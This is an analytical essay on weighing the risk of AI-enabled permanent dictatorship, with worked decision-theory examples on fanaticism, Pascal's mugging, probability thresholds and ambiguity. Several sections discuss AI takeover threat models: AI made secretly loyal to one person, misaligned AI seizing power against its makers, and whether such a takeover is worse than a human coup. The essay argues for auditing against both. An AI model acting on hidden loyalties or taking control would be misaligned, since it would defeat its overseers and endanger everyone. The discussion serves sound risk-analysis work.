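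Thorstad's distinction between one century's risk and the risk over all time also affects how modest a claim sounds. Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives, assuming a billion people could live on Earth for a billion years. But for humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving that long, the risk has to stay below about 2 in a million per century for the next ten million centuries, which people alive now can't arrange.

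Thorstad models only extinction, so his results don't transfer directly to dictatorship. A free society might protect itself in ways that last, for example by building military AI that no single person can command, and then *t* would fall for later centuries too. But a protection may also be temporary. Suppose the 0.3% risk is spread evenly over the century, and a law against hidden loyalties in AI would halve it but last only 20 years before a government repealed it. The law removes 0.3% × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03 percentage points of risk. If all the danger falls in those 20 years, because that is when AI first makes a lasting seizure of power possible, the same law removes 0.15 percentage points, five times as much.

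### Why the option that looks best is probably overrated

Once the minister has estimated the value of every option, she will want to choose the one with the highest estimate. Decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler showed in 2006 that this leads to disappointment even if the estimates have no bias, an effect they called the optimizer's curse. If several options are equally good and the estimates contain random errors, the highest estimate is usually the one with the largest upward error. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three such options and about 1.5 with ten.

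The curse is worst where errors are largest, so it is especially relevant to permanent dictatorship. A speculative project can easily look ten times better than it is, unlike a vaccination programme backed by good trials. Funders who search widely for the most valuable project will tend to choose the one whose value is most overestimated.

The remedy is to start from a prior, a view of how good such projects usually are, and move each estimate towards it. The less reliable the estimate, the further it should move. If the prior and the errors are normally distributed, the corrected estimate is

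prior mean + *w* × (estimate − prior mean), where *w* = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance).

Suppose projects that cost $10 million typically reduce the risk of permanent dictatorship by 0.01 points, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Two proposals reach the minister:

| | Estimate | Standard error | Weight *w* | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing military AI | 0.03 points | 0.005 | 0.8 | 0.026 points |
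| New kind of treaty | 0.05 points | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.014 points |

The correction puts the auditing ahead of the treaty, which had looked much better. The minister still has reason to consider the treaty. If research cut the standard error of the treaty estimate to 0.01 and the estimate stayed at 0.05, its weight would rise to 0.5 and the corrected figure to 0.03, higher than the auditing's.

Choosing the prior is the hard part, because nobody has a record of successful and failed projects against permanent tyranny. These figures also assume that extremely good projects are very rare. If a few projects are hundreds of times better than the rest, as some people believe of charities, a high estimate deserves more trust. The curse comes from choosing among estimates, so it isn't evidence that the risk of dictatorship is low. Readers make the same mistake when they pick a published figure because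 it is the most alarming or the most soothing.

### When preventing a catastrophe makes tyranny likelier

Some actions reduce one risk and increase another. If a measure lowers the chance of extinction by Δ*E* and raises the chance of permanent tyranny by Δ*T*, it is worth adopting when

Δ*E* × (loss from extinction) > Δ*T* × (loss from tyranny) + cost.

Caplan warns that fear of catastrophe could lead to a totalitarian world government, a warning that concerns the right-hand side. According to the older profile by 80,000 Hours, he thinks fascism and communism persuaded people that they faced a grave danger which only great sacrifices could overcome. He also thinks totalitarian regimes softened partly because news reached them that people lived much better in other countries, and under a world government there would be no other countries to compare with. He recommends protecting individual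 liberties, publicising what past totalitarian regimes did, and opposing the merger of countries into larger unions.

Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* presents the opposing consideration. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Every ball so far has been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but if anyone could have made one in a kitchen, ordinary policing could not have prevented the destruction of cities. Bostrom argues that survival in such a world might need extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. 80,000 Hours thinks critics are wrong to read this as a call for a global surveillance state, because his claim depends on how dangerous technology turns out to be.

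Caplan puts the probability of a thousand-year tyranny at 25% if the number of countries falls to one and 0.1% if it doesn't fall. If the difference is entirely due to unification, a world government adds about 25 percentage points to the risk. Suppose that such a tyranny is as bad as extinction. World government would then have to cut the chance of extinction over the same thousand years by about 25 points to offset the added risk.

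If the extinction risk is 5% a century, the total over ten centuries is about 40%. Halving the risk per century lowers the total to 22%, a gain of 18 points, which is less than the 25 needed to break even. The world government would have to cut the risk to about 1.6% a century. If the risk started below 2.8% a century, even eliminating it wouldn't justify unification. But if a thousand-year tyranny is only half as bad as extinction, because humanity might recover afterwards, the break-even gain falls to 12.5 points and halving the risk is enough.

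Caplan's figures probably overstate the effect of unification itself. Countries might unite after a conquest or in a panic, and those circumstances would account for some of the extra tyranny. A voluntary federation with strong courts should be safer. But Caplan would reject a 5% estimate for the risk of extinction, since nuclear war is the only commonly discussed catastrophe that gives him pause. So the two camps could agree on the condition and still reach opposite conclusions, mainly because they disagree about how dangerous technology is.

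80,000 Hours hasn't decided how to make this trade. It thinks more global cooperation is likely to be worth some risk, and suggests working out which dangers need global institutions and which individual states can handle. It would also like surveillance that is more compatible with privacy and public oversight. These proposals lower Δ*T* without giving up much of Δ*E*.

Other measures avoid the conflict. Better protective equipment against biological weapons would save lives in an attack and make it harder to extort obedience by threatening one. The entrepreneur Vitalik Buterin calls the search for such technologies "defensive acceleration". Few of them are as clearly beneficial as protective equipment. Encryption protects criminals as well as dissidents, and a totalitarian state could use strong cybersecurity to stop other countries from shutting down a dangerous AI programme on its territory.

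### One AI project or several

The same trade-off arises over who should build advanced AI. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single centralised project with several competing ones on racing, security and the concentration of power.

A single American project would end the race between Western companies, which might otherwise skimp on safety to get ahead. But regulation could restrain that race too, and rival companies have some incentive to scrutinise one another's systems. A single project could either ease or worsen the race with China. Pooling computing power might give the United States a longer lead and more time to pause, but China might respond by centralising its own efforts or blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy could also slow the American project, and stopping it would be politically hard if its purpose was to beat China.

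It is just as uncertain whether one AI project would be more secure than several. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and better access to government protection, while several would be only as secure as the weakest of them. But a single project would be such a valuable target that other states might attack it earlier and harder.

A single project would more clearly concentrate power. If it had no rivals, fewer outsiders would have the skill to discover that someone had made its AI secretly loyal to himself. It would also have no commercial need to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world would fall behind. Its designers could add checks and balances, but these would be policies, which are easier to abolish by decree than competition is. Forethought asks what would make a project obey them once it had become enormously powerful.

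Forethought very tentatively guesses that centralising would do more harm than good because of the danger of concentrated power. It puts more weight on the claim that nobody should be confident that centralising would be good. It gives no probabilities, so the following ones are invented. If a single project cuts the risk of an AI takeover from 10% to 8% but raises the risk of permanent dictatorship from 1% to 3%, it is worthwhile only if a dictatorship is less bad than an AI takeover. If China speeds up in response, so that the takeover risk falls by only half a point, the project is worthwhile only if a dictatorship is less than a quarter as bad as a takeover.

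Several AI projects might compete only briefly. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes AI improving very rapidly, after which the first project to build AGI decides what happens next for the world. The faster AI improves, the less protection the other projects provide, and the more it matters who controls the first project and under what rules.

### Whether a human takeover could be the lesser harm

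The comparison between one project and several depends on whether rule by a dictator is better or worse than rule by misaligned AI. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards the dictator being worse. Evolution often favoured selfishness and cruelty in people, whereas companies train AI systems to be helpful and honest and can monitor them far more closely than any society monitors its members. A person willing to seize the world is also likely to be unusually ruthless, and may want revenge or enjoy other people's pain, while an AI with strange goals would have no particular reason to do either.

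The AI in this comparison is also worse than a typical AI, since it has taken over against its makers' wishes. Davidson accepts this but thinks its training might have failed only in part, giving it fairly good values without making it accept human control. He admits that future systems may be less kind than current ones, because more of their training will reward them for finishing tasks. He also grants that a dictator with complete security and unlimited wealth would have fewer practical reasons to be cruel.

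In the online discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader objected that AI systems trained by reward often learn goals quite different from the intended ones, and that many such goals would lead to human extinction, which almost no competent person wants. The reader added that people under a dictator could still hope for change. Another replied that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed them. This reader argued that with AI to do the work, someone like Hitler might kill more than 95% of humanity and leave the rest powerless, which would be little different from extinction.

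I don't think a dictator's need for other people should reassure us, because AI that replaces soldiers and workers removes that need. But Davidson's evidence about kindness comes mostly from AI systems that aren't capable of taking over, and strange goals are far more likely than ordinary human ones to lead to extinction. I expect human takeover to be somewhat less bad than AI takeover on average, but with a greater chance of deliberate cruelty.

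If human takeover is the lesser harm, a further argument says that one might even be welcome, because it would end the race that makes an AI takeover likely. Let *a* be the chance of an AI takeover without a coup and *a*′ the chance after one, and let *h* be the loss from human takeover as a share of the loss from AI takeover. A coup reduces the expected loss only if

*a*′ + (1 − *a*′)*h* < *a*, or *h* < (*a* − *a*′)/(1 − *a*′).

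If the chance of AI takeover is 10% and a coup would eliminate it, *h* must be below 10%, so the dictator would have to preserve more than 90% of the value of the future. If the coup would only lower the chance from 30% to 10%, *h* must be below about 22%. Hardly any description of permanent tyranny meets either condition.

A coup might not lower the risk of AI takeover much, either. Rivals abroad would still be racing to build AI, and a leader who seized power with AI would have to trust it with his army while most people who could check it opposed him. Davidson told AXRP that a president who wrongly believed his AI was loyal would be laying the groundwork for its takeover. If the AI did hand him power and keep obeying him, that would suggest its training had worked and the danger he claimed to be averting had been small.

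The argument is also dangerous to act on. Anyone who hopes to rule can claim that his own takeover would prevent a worse one, and each person who believes this gives the others a reason to seize power first. Auditing AI systems for both hidden loyalties and hidden goals reduces both risks, and it doesn't require anyone to decide which takeover would be worse.

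## Whether very small probabilities of enormous losses should count in full

The minister's calculations multiplied a change in probability by the size of a loss. If the loss is large enough, the product is large however small the change is, and a tyranny that controlled most of the future could be an enormous loss. The same formula applies to a 0.3% risk and a risk of one in a quadrillion, but many people would accept this reasoning for the first and not for the second.

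### Pascal's mugging

In Bostrom's *Pascal’s mugging* (2009), a short dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet anyway. In return, he promises to use magic to give Pascal extra days of happy life. The 10 livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, who thinks that twice as many happy days are twice as good and always maximises expected value. He puts the chance that the mugger has magical powers and will keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger therefore promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal's expected gain is

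(1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion) − 1 = 99 days,

and he hands over the wallet.

Pascal could have replied that bigger promises are less believable. Earlier in the dialogue he gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would bring back ten times the money, but a much lower chance of 2,000 times the money. If Pascal's credence always fell at least as fast as the promise grew, no promise could tempt him.

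Credences that fall so fast are hard to justify. In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), which named the problem, a mugger demands five dollars and threatens to kill 3^^^^3 people in a simulation. In this notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with 7.6 trillion threes in it, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still. One standard way of assigning initial probabilities gives lower ones to hypotheses that take longer to describe. But a huge number can have a short description, so the number of victims can grow far faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that reasoned this way and had no instinct to dismiss the mugger.

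Some readers of his post objected that the mugger might be just as likely to kill the people if he got the money, so the two possibilities cancel out. Yudkowsky had already considered this objection. Unless the two probabilities are exactly equal, the tiny difference between them, multiplied by 3^^^^3 lives, is still large enough to determine the choice.

In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks for a pint in a pub. He relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action affects it, rather than on magic. A fundraiser could similarly claim that a £5 donation has a 1 in 10^20 chance of saving 10^30 future people from permanent tyranny, which would give an expected benefit of 10 billion people saved.

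### The stepwise argument for fanaticism

Fanaticism is the view that any sure good is worse than a tiny chance of some sufficiently large good. For losses, it means that for any certain loss *x* and any probability *p* above zero, a chance *p* of some large enough finite loss *y* is worse than *x*. People who maximise expected value and see no limit to how bad things can get must accept this, because the expected loss is greater than *x* whenever *y* is larger than *x*/*p*.

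Mild versions of this reasoning are familiar. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) describes a woman who misses her mother's birthday because she has a cough. The cough is probably an allergy, but it might be COVID-19, and her grandfather will be there. Her sacrifice is probably pointless, but she may still be right to make it.

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues, without assuming expected value theory, that it is hard to find a point at which a much larger payoff no longer makes up for a slightly lower probability. Suppose one option saves a single life for certain, while another saves 10 billion lives with a probability of 0.999999. The second seems better. A third option that saves vastly more lives with a slightly lower probability seems better still. If each option in such a sequence is better than the one before, the last is better than the first, even though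 the last option's chance of saving anyone can be as small as we like.

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) use a similar sequence to set out a choice between three uncomfortable views. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years but works with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket would give 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is less than 1 in 10^21, and its owner dies that night.

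Anyone who thinks every swap was an improvement, and that the final option is therefore better than the first, accepts fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. Someone who would refuse a swap accepts what they call timidity, the view that at some point a slight fall in the probability of a payoff outweighs any increase in its size. The remaining possibility is to deny transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

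People who deny transitivity may be open to exploitation through what philosophers call a money pump. Gustafsson (2022) describes someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. She starts with A, trades it for C, trades C for B, and then pays a small sum to get A back, so she ends up with what she started with and less money.

The stepwise argument also works for losses. Ten years of world tyranny with a probability of 0.999 seems worse than one year for certain, a hundred years with a probability of 0.998 seems worse still, and so on. After about 10,300 steps, the probability has fallen to 1 in 30,000 and the tyranny lasts 10^10,300 years. Physics may well rule out anyone existing for that long, so a person could accept fanaticism in principle and hope never to face such a choice. But unless she is certain about the physics, a mugger can appeal to the small chance that she is wrong.

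### Russell's reply

Wilkinson accepts that some people will find it easier to refuse one of the trades than to accept fanaticism. Both he and Beckstead and Thomas therefore give further arguments against refusing. One concerns events that nobody can affect:

| | Probability *p* | Probability *q* | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option B | *n* lives | *n* lives | 0 |
| Option C | *n* + *N* lives | 0 | 0 |

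Timidity implies that in some case like this C is no better than B, even if *N* is a trillion times *n* and *p* is a trillion times *q*. Suppose that the *n* lives in the first column are in a distant galaxy and would exist whatever we did. Choosing B then creates *n* lives with probability *q*, while choosing C creates a trillion times as many with a trillion times the probability. C is obviously better. The timid verdict seems to depend on what happens in a galaxy that our choice doesn't affect.

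The general principle behind this argument is separability: if one option is better than another, it stays better when we add the same unaffected background to both. Russell shows that separability leads to a contradiction if all that matters is the number of happy lives. His example uses a coin that someone flips until it lands heads, plus one bonus coin. Lottery W creates 2 lives if the first heads comes on the first flip, 4 if it comes on the second, 8 if it comes on the third, and so on. X and Y also depend on the bonus coin:

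| | Bonus heads: 1st flip | 2nd | 3rd | Bonus tails: 1st flip | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X + Y | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

X gives a half chance of 1 life, a quarter chance of 3 and an eighth chance of 7. W gives the same chances of 2, 4 and 8, so W is better than X. For the same reason, W is better than Y. By separability, running W here and W again in a distant galaxy must then be better than running X here and Y there. But the last row of the table is exactly twice the first, so the two combinations produce the same number of lives in every case, and neither can be better.

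Wilkinson's favourite argument concerns uncertainty about the past. Suppose someone who rejects fanaticism is very unsure how much good and bad happened in the ancient Indus Valley. If her uncertainty takes a certain form, she must prefer a risky option to a safe one when she considers the total value of the world. Yet she knows that if she resolved her uncertainty by studying the history, she would no longer prefer the risky option, whatever she learned. Wilkinson finds this deeply irrational.

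Russell replies that the general principle behind this argument is also inconsistent with fanaticism. The St Petersburg game, which Beckstead and Thomas use as an example, shows why fanatics have a similar problem. It pays $2 if a coin first lands heads on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. As Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* explains, the game's expected payoff is infinite, although the player will probably win $4 or less. If the prizes are units of value instead of dollars, someone who maximises expected value would trade any prize she had won for a fresh game. So if she holds a ticket for one game, she knows she will want to swap whatever she wins for another game, even though the two games are equally good beforehand.

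Russell thinks weaker versions of both principles can support fanaticism, and he doesn't claim that it is false. He concludes that every consistent view he has found is very strange, which seems a fair verdict on the whole debate. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues that the intuitions against fanaticism are untenable in their full generality. In *In Defence of Moderation*, Barrett compares decision theory to classical mechanics, which works well for ordinary objects and speeds but fails at the extremes. Just as an engineer can build a bridge without relativity, a minister may be able to buy a safeguard without settling what to do about probabilities of 1 in 10^21.

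Beckstead and Thomas show that a fanatic must prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good, and the same reasoning applies to losses. If a tyranny could be literally endless and endlessly bad, a fanatic would care more about a 1 in 10^30 chance of it than about the certain death of everyone alive. She would also have to prefer the smallest reduction in that chance to any finite benefit. For a fanatic, it therefore matters greatly whether "permanent" means a thousand years or for ever.

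### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

The oldest way to avoid fanaticism is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter in 1714. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of 1 in 10,000, because a healthy man of 56 has roughly that chance of dying within the next day and doesn't fear it.

Two recent philosophers have defended the idea. Nicholas Smith argues that people make decisions with limited time and limited precision, so any reasonable rule must allow a margin of error. Everyone agrees that we may ignore an outcome with a probability of zero, so we may also ignore one whose probability is within a small margin of zero. Wilkinson replies that the same tolerance would apply to the new rule. If we may ignore anything below 1 in 10,000, a margin of error lets us ignore anything below 2 in 10,000, then 3 in 10,000,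 and eventually everything. (Smith himself seems to favour a threshold that varies with the choice, which need not rule out fanaticism.)

Bradley Monton argues that maximising expected value works well over a long run of similar bets, but people live only once, and nobody lives long enough to expect to win a bet at one in a trillion. Wilkinson answers that the value of the world depends on countless decisions by countless people, so long shots do succeed across all of them. His answer is less convincing for permanent dictatorship, because humanity has only one future to lose, and a million people working against the same tyranny are all betting on the same outcome.

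The simplest kind of threshold, which ignores any outcome whose probability is too low, fails because an outcome's probability depends on how finely outcomes are divided. Pruss (2022) describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. The game is clearly worth playing, but every single result has a tiny probability, so someone who ignores tiny probabilities has nothing left to consider. The 0.3% estimate for stable totalitarianism can disappear in the same way. If it is divided equally among 50 possible regimes, distinguished by country and ideology, each has a probability of 0.006%, which is below Buffon's threshold of 0.01%, even though the total is thirty times that threshold.

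A better version, called tail discounting, avoids this problem. It ranks all outcomes from worst to best and ignores the most extreme ones at each end, up to the threshold. Fifty similar tyrannies are ranked together at the bad end, so dividing them more finely makes no difference. But tail discounting gives absurd results near the threshold. If the threshold is 1 in 10,000, a chance of permanent tyranny just below it would be no worse than a chance of a broken window just above it.

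*Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* raises another objection, which is that people who use tail discounting are open to money pumps. The philosopher Petra Kosonen has pressed this objection and the one about dividing outcomes. Suppose a government ignores risks below 1 in 10,000. There is a 1% chance of a political crisis next year, and a crisis would carry a 0.5% risk of permanent tyranny unless the government spent £1 billion on a safeguard. The overall risk is

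0.01 × 0.005 = 0.00005,

or 1 in 20,000, so today the government thinks the safeguard isn't worth planning for. It also knows that if the crisis came, the risk would be 1 in 200 and it would buy the safeguard. From today's point of view that would be a mistake with an expected cost of £10 million. So the government would pay somebody £1 million now to make the purchase impossible. It could have gone without the safeguard for nothing, simply by not buying it.

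Rethink Priorities defends rounding down on epistemic grounds. A 1 in a billion chance in a fair lottery comes from a calculation that anyone can check, whereas a 1 in a billion credence that a mugger has magical powers is little more than a way of expressing disbelief. That is a good reason to distrust very small credences, but not always a reason to lower them. Allowing for a mistaken argument often raises the estimate of a tiny risk. The earlier correction for model error, for example, raised the 1 in 30,000 estimate to about 1 in 1,000 under modest assumptions.

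### A limit on how bad things can get

Another way to avoid fanaticism is to set upper and lower bounds on utility, the number a decision theory assigns to how good or bad an outcome is. A tiny probability then can't produce an enormous expected loss.

Suppose the badness of *T* years of world tyranny is

*T*/(*T* + 1,000).

A thousand years of tyranny has a badness of 0.5, ten thousand years has a badness of about 0.91, and no tyranny can reach 1. A 0.3% chance of endless tyranny is about as bad as a certain three years of it, and a 1 in 30,000 chance is about as bad as a certain 12 days. Both chances still carry some weight, while the mugger's threats carry almost none.

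The drawback is that later victims matter less than earlier ones because they come later. Beckstead and Thomas are sceptical of any such limit, especially for suffering, since an extra year of misery doesn't seem less bad just because many others have already been miserable. The formula also makes the importance of preventing a tyranny depend on unrelated events. If astronomers discovered that some extinct civilisation had suffered ten thousand years of tyranny, and we counted those years too, preventing a thousand-year tyranny on Earth would become about 66 times less important.

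A limit on badness also encourages terrible gambles. Under this formula, ten thousand years of tyranny for certain is worse than an even chance of a trillion years, because the gamble scores only about 0.5. People who wanted to avoid reckless bets would end up risking the worst outcomes. With a higher limit, the same problems would arise for longer tyrannies.

Even someone who finds bounded utility convincing may not be able to rely on it. Beckstead and Thomas consider a person who is unsure which theory of value is right and so maximises expected utility across all of them. If she gives any credence to a theory with no bound, its enormous values will dominate the total at extreme stakes, and she will behave like a fanatic. She can avoid this by acting only on the theory she thinks most likely, but then she ignores every other theory, even one she thinks almost as likely.

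### Two kinds of risk aversion

It might seem that a cautious person should give less weight to remote possibilities. Whether she should depends on what she is cautious about. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory separates how much a person values outcomes from how she feels about risk. A risk function *r* changes the weight of each probability, and the value of an option is the sum, over all its outcomes *x*, of

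[*r*(chance of *x* or better) − *r*(chance of better than *x*)] × utility of *x*.

If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. A risk-averse person might have *r*(*p*) = *p*². Suppose there is a 0.3% chance of permanent tyranny and a 99.7% chance of a free future. The free future gets a weight of 0.997², or about 0.994. The tyranny gets the rest:

1 − 0.997² ≈ 0.006.

This function roughly doubles the weight of any small probability of the worst outcome, so a 0.3% risk counts as about 0.6%, and 1 in 30,000 counts as about 1 in 15,000. Risk aversion of this kind makes preventing catastrophe more important, but it doesn't avoid fanaticism, because a sufficiently large loss can still outweigh any small probability, whether or not we double it.

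The direction of the effect depends on which outcome is unlikely. Suppose a pessimist thinks humanity has only a 1% chance of a free future, and that some policy would raise it to 1.1%. Under *r*(*p*) = *p*², the policy raises the weight on a free future from 0.01% to 0.0121%, a gain of 0.0021 percentage points instead of 0.1. For her, the same risk aversion makes the policy almost fifty times less valuable.

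Many donors are averse to a different risk, that their own money will achieve nothing. Imagine a donor who can either save one life for certain or lower the risk of permanent tyranny from 0.3% to 0.2999%. Suppose preventing the tyranny is worth as much as saving 10 million lives. The reduction in risk is one in a million, so its expected value is 10 lives saved.

| How the donor treats risk | Saving one life | Lowering the risk of tyranny |
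|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1 | 10 |
| Averse to risk about how the world goes | 1 | About 20 |
| Averse to risk about the difference she makes | 1 | 0.00001 |

The last two rows both use *r*(*p*) = *p*². In the middle row she applies it to the state of the world, so lowering the chance of the worst outcome counts roughly double. In the bottom row she applies it to her own contribution, which has a one in a million chance of being worth 10 million lives, and that chance gets a weight of one in a trillion.

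Hilary Greaves, Teruji Thomas, Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill criticise the second attitude in *On the Desire to Make a Difference*. They argue that it can conflict with wanting the world to go well, because people who each want to be sure of making a difference can together produce a worse result. If a thousand donors face the choice in the table and all choose the certain option, they save a thousand lives. If they all choose the other option, they lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth 10,000 lives in expectation. Choosing the certain option keeps each donor from wasting her money, but the result is worse in expectation by the standard they all say they care about.

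### The dismal theorem

Economists found a related problem while studying climate change. In 2009 Martin Weitzman published what he called the dismal theorem, which shows that under certain assumptions the expected loss from a risk is infinite, even though the worst outcomes are extremely unlikely.

A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster, which might leave people with a half, a quarter, an eighth or any smaller fraction of their present consumption. Each halving of consumption is half as likely as the one before. Economists usually assume that an extra pound is worth more to people who have less, and in one common model halving a person's consumption makes an extra pound four times as valuable. The expected value of an extra pound after the disaster is then

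0.01 × (½ × 4 + ¼ × 16 + ⅛ × 64 + …) = 0.01 × (2 + 4 + 8 + …),

which has no limit. If an extra pound in the future is worth infinitely much, people today should give up almost everything to provide it. But if each halving of consumption were only a tenth as likely as the last, the terms would shrink and the total would be finite. The result depends on fat tails, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly as they get worse. Weitzman thought that fat tails were natural when data are scarce, because people then have to be unsure how widely outcomes vary as well as what the average is.

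William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, also from 2009, that the theorem holds only under very restrictive conditions. The tail has to be fat enough, and the value of an extra pound has to grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second assumption also implies that society should pay almost any amount to reduce a tiny risk of total ruin from any source, such as an asteroid, and no society does this. A slight change to the model, such as setting a minimum level of consumption, removes the infinity. Weitzman could fairly answer that the total then depends heavily on the minimum chosen, and that nobody has good evidence for what it should be.

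For dictatorship, the fat tail would be in how long a regime lasts. Under the simple power law described earlier, in which doubling the time halves the number of surviving regimes, the expected lifespan of a regime is infinite. Suppose a regime has already reached its hundredth year. If we stop counting at year *T*, its expected total lifespan is

100 + 100 × ln(*T*/100) years.

Stopping at a million years gives an expected loss of about 1,000 years, and stopping at a billion gives about 1,700. The infinity therefore has little practical effect here, since a thousandfold increase in the time limit less than doubles the expected loss. The tail matters much more to someone who thinks there is even a small chance that AI could make a regime almost impossible to remove, because that chance would dominate the average, as it dominated the thousand-year forecast earlier. The important question is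 then how far any policy available today would reduce that chance.

### Whether permanent dictatorship is a Pascal's mugging

80,000 Hours now estimates the probability at 0.3%, which is thirty times Buffon's threshold. Its first estimate, 1 in 30,000, was a third of the threshold. A person who followed Buffon strictly would have ignored the danger in 2024 and counted it in full after the revision, though only one author's way of dividing the event into steps and the probabilities he gave them had changed.

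The length of the forecast matters just as much. A 0.3% risk spread evenly over a century is about 1 in 33,000 per year, which is below the threshold again. Buffon's own example has this problem, because a man who ignores a 1 in 10,000 risk of death every day is ignoring a risk of about 3.6% a year. Anyone who uses a threshold therefore has to say what period it covers. For a permanent outcome, the natural period is the whole time in which it could begin.

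One person's chance of preventing the outcome is far smaller than any of these figures. *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* estimates that spending $1 billion on AI safety would reduce the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. If money spent against dictatorship worked equally well, and every dollar reduced the risk by the same amount, a donor who gave $10,000 would have a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing it.

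| What the threshold applies to | Probability | Above 1 in 10,000? |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome, on the current estimate | About 1 in 330 | Yes |
| The outcome, on the first estimate | 1 in 30,000 | No |
| A joint effort that halves the current estimate | About 1 in 670 | Yes |
| $1 billion of spending | 1 in 100,000 | No |
| One donor's $10,000 | 1 in 10 billion | No |

If the threshold applies to each act, hardly anyone has a reason to act against permanent dictatorship. But then 100,000 donors who could together give $1 billion would each keep their money, and so would the donors who could give the next billion. A threshold on acts is also easy to manipulate, because a government could justify abandoning any large programme by dividing it into enough small decisions.

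Applying the threshold to everyone's acts together avoids this. Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, takes seriously the view that very small probabilities shouldn't dictate what people do, but argues that the far future can still be important if people ignore them. She argues partly that the probability of human extinction may be high enough to pass a reasonable threshold, and that people should consider the chance that they prevent it collectively. The same reasoning applies to dictatorship if the risk is anywhere near 0.3%. However, it is hard to decide who belongs to the group. A donor can count only on people who might join in, and the table assumes that enough of them would for the joint effort.

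Applying the threshold only to the probability of the outcome would exclude too little. Once that probability is above the threshold, any reduction in it counts in full, even one of 1 in 10^20. The fundraiser asking for £5 could then say that permanent tyranny is a 0.3% risk, which is above the threshold, and multiply his tiny reduction by 10^30 people. Rejecting his argument requires a limit on how large a loss can count, or a requirement that the joint effort reduce the risk appreciably.

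That requirement separates permanent dictatorship from Pascal's mugging. Even if everyone in the world handed over their wallets, the chance that the mugger had magical powers would still be about one in a quadrillion. But if many people worked on inspecting military AI for hidden loyalties, they might remove a noticeable part of the risk of a lasting coup. The probability of such a coup and the probability that the joint effort succeeds would not be tiny, even though each person's share would be, like one vote in a national election.

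Most decisions by governments and large funders therefore don't depend on fanaticism. A law that cuts the risk of permanent dictatorship by 0.03 percentage points has a 1 in 3,300 chance of preventing it. That is above Buffon's threshold, and the loss would be enormous even if we counted only the first few generations of victims. The dispute matters much more to someone deciding whether to give up a large, certain benefit for a project with a one in a trillion chance of success, which could be justified only by appealing to trillions of future lives.

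## Choosing when no single probability can be defended

The published estimates run from 0.003% to about 10%, if Davidson's figure for a coup is included, and there is so little evidence for choosing between them that the minister may not trust any of them. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for deciding what to do without using a single probability. The rules sometimes lead to different choices, and each has a known flaw.

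### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described two urns that each hold 100 balls. The first has 50 red and 50 black. The second also has only red and black balls, but nobody knows how many of each. A player chooses an urn and a colour, draws a ball, and wins $100 if it matches. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer the first urn for either colour.

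No single credence explains this. Someone who would rather bet on red from the first urn must think red has less than a 50% chance in the second. If they would also rather bet on black from the first urn, they must think black has less than a 50% chance in the second too. But every ball in the second urn is red or black, so the two chances have to add up to 100%.

The players may be making a mistake. Alternatively, we can describe their beliefs with an imprecise probability, which is a range or set of probabilities used when the evidence doesn't single out one number. For red in the second urn, the range might be 0 to 100%.

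A range shows how much evidence lies behind a belief. A player who has counted the balls in the first urn and a player who knows nothing about the second could both report 50%, even though only the first player has evidence for that number. Ranges also fit the way people hesitate. Someone may be unable to say whether permanent dictatorship this century is more likely than drawing the one marked ball from an urn of 200, and she will probably still be unable to say after an unmarked ball is removed. If she had a single credence of exactly 1 in 200, removing that ball would lead her to judge the draw more likely than dictatorship.

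The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that using a range of probabilities leads people to turn down guaranteed gains. Suppose someone puts the probability of a claim between 10% and 80%. She is offered a bet that pays $15 if the claim is false and costs her $10 if it is true. Right afterwards, she is offered the reverse bet, which pays $15 if the claim is true and costs her $10 if it is false. Accepting both guarantees her $5. But the first bet has an expected loss of $5 at 80%, and the second has an expected loss of $7.50 at 10%, so a cautious person could refuse both. Defenders of ranges reply that she should judge the two bets together as one plan. That works if she knows about both in advance, but a government making thousands of separate decisions often doesn't know which choices it will face later.

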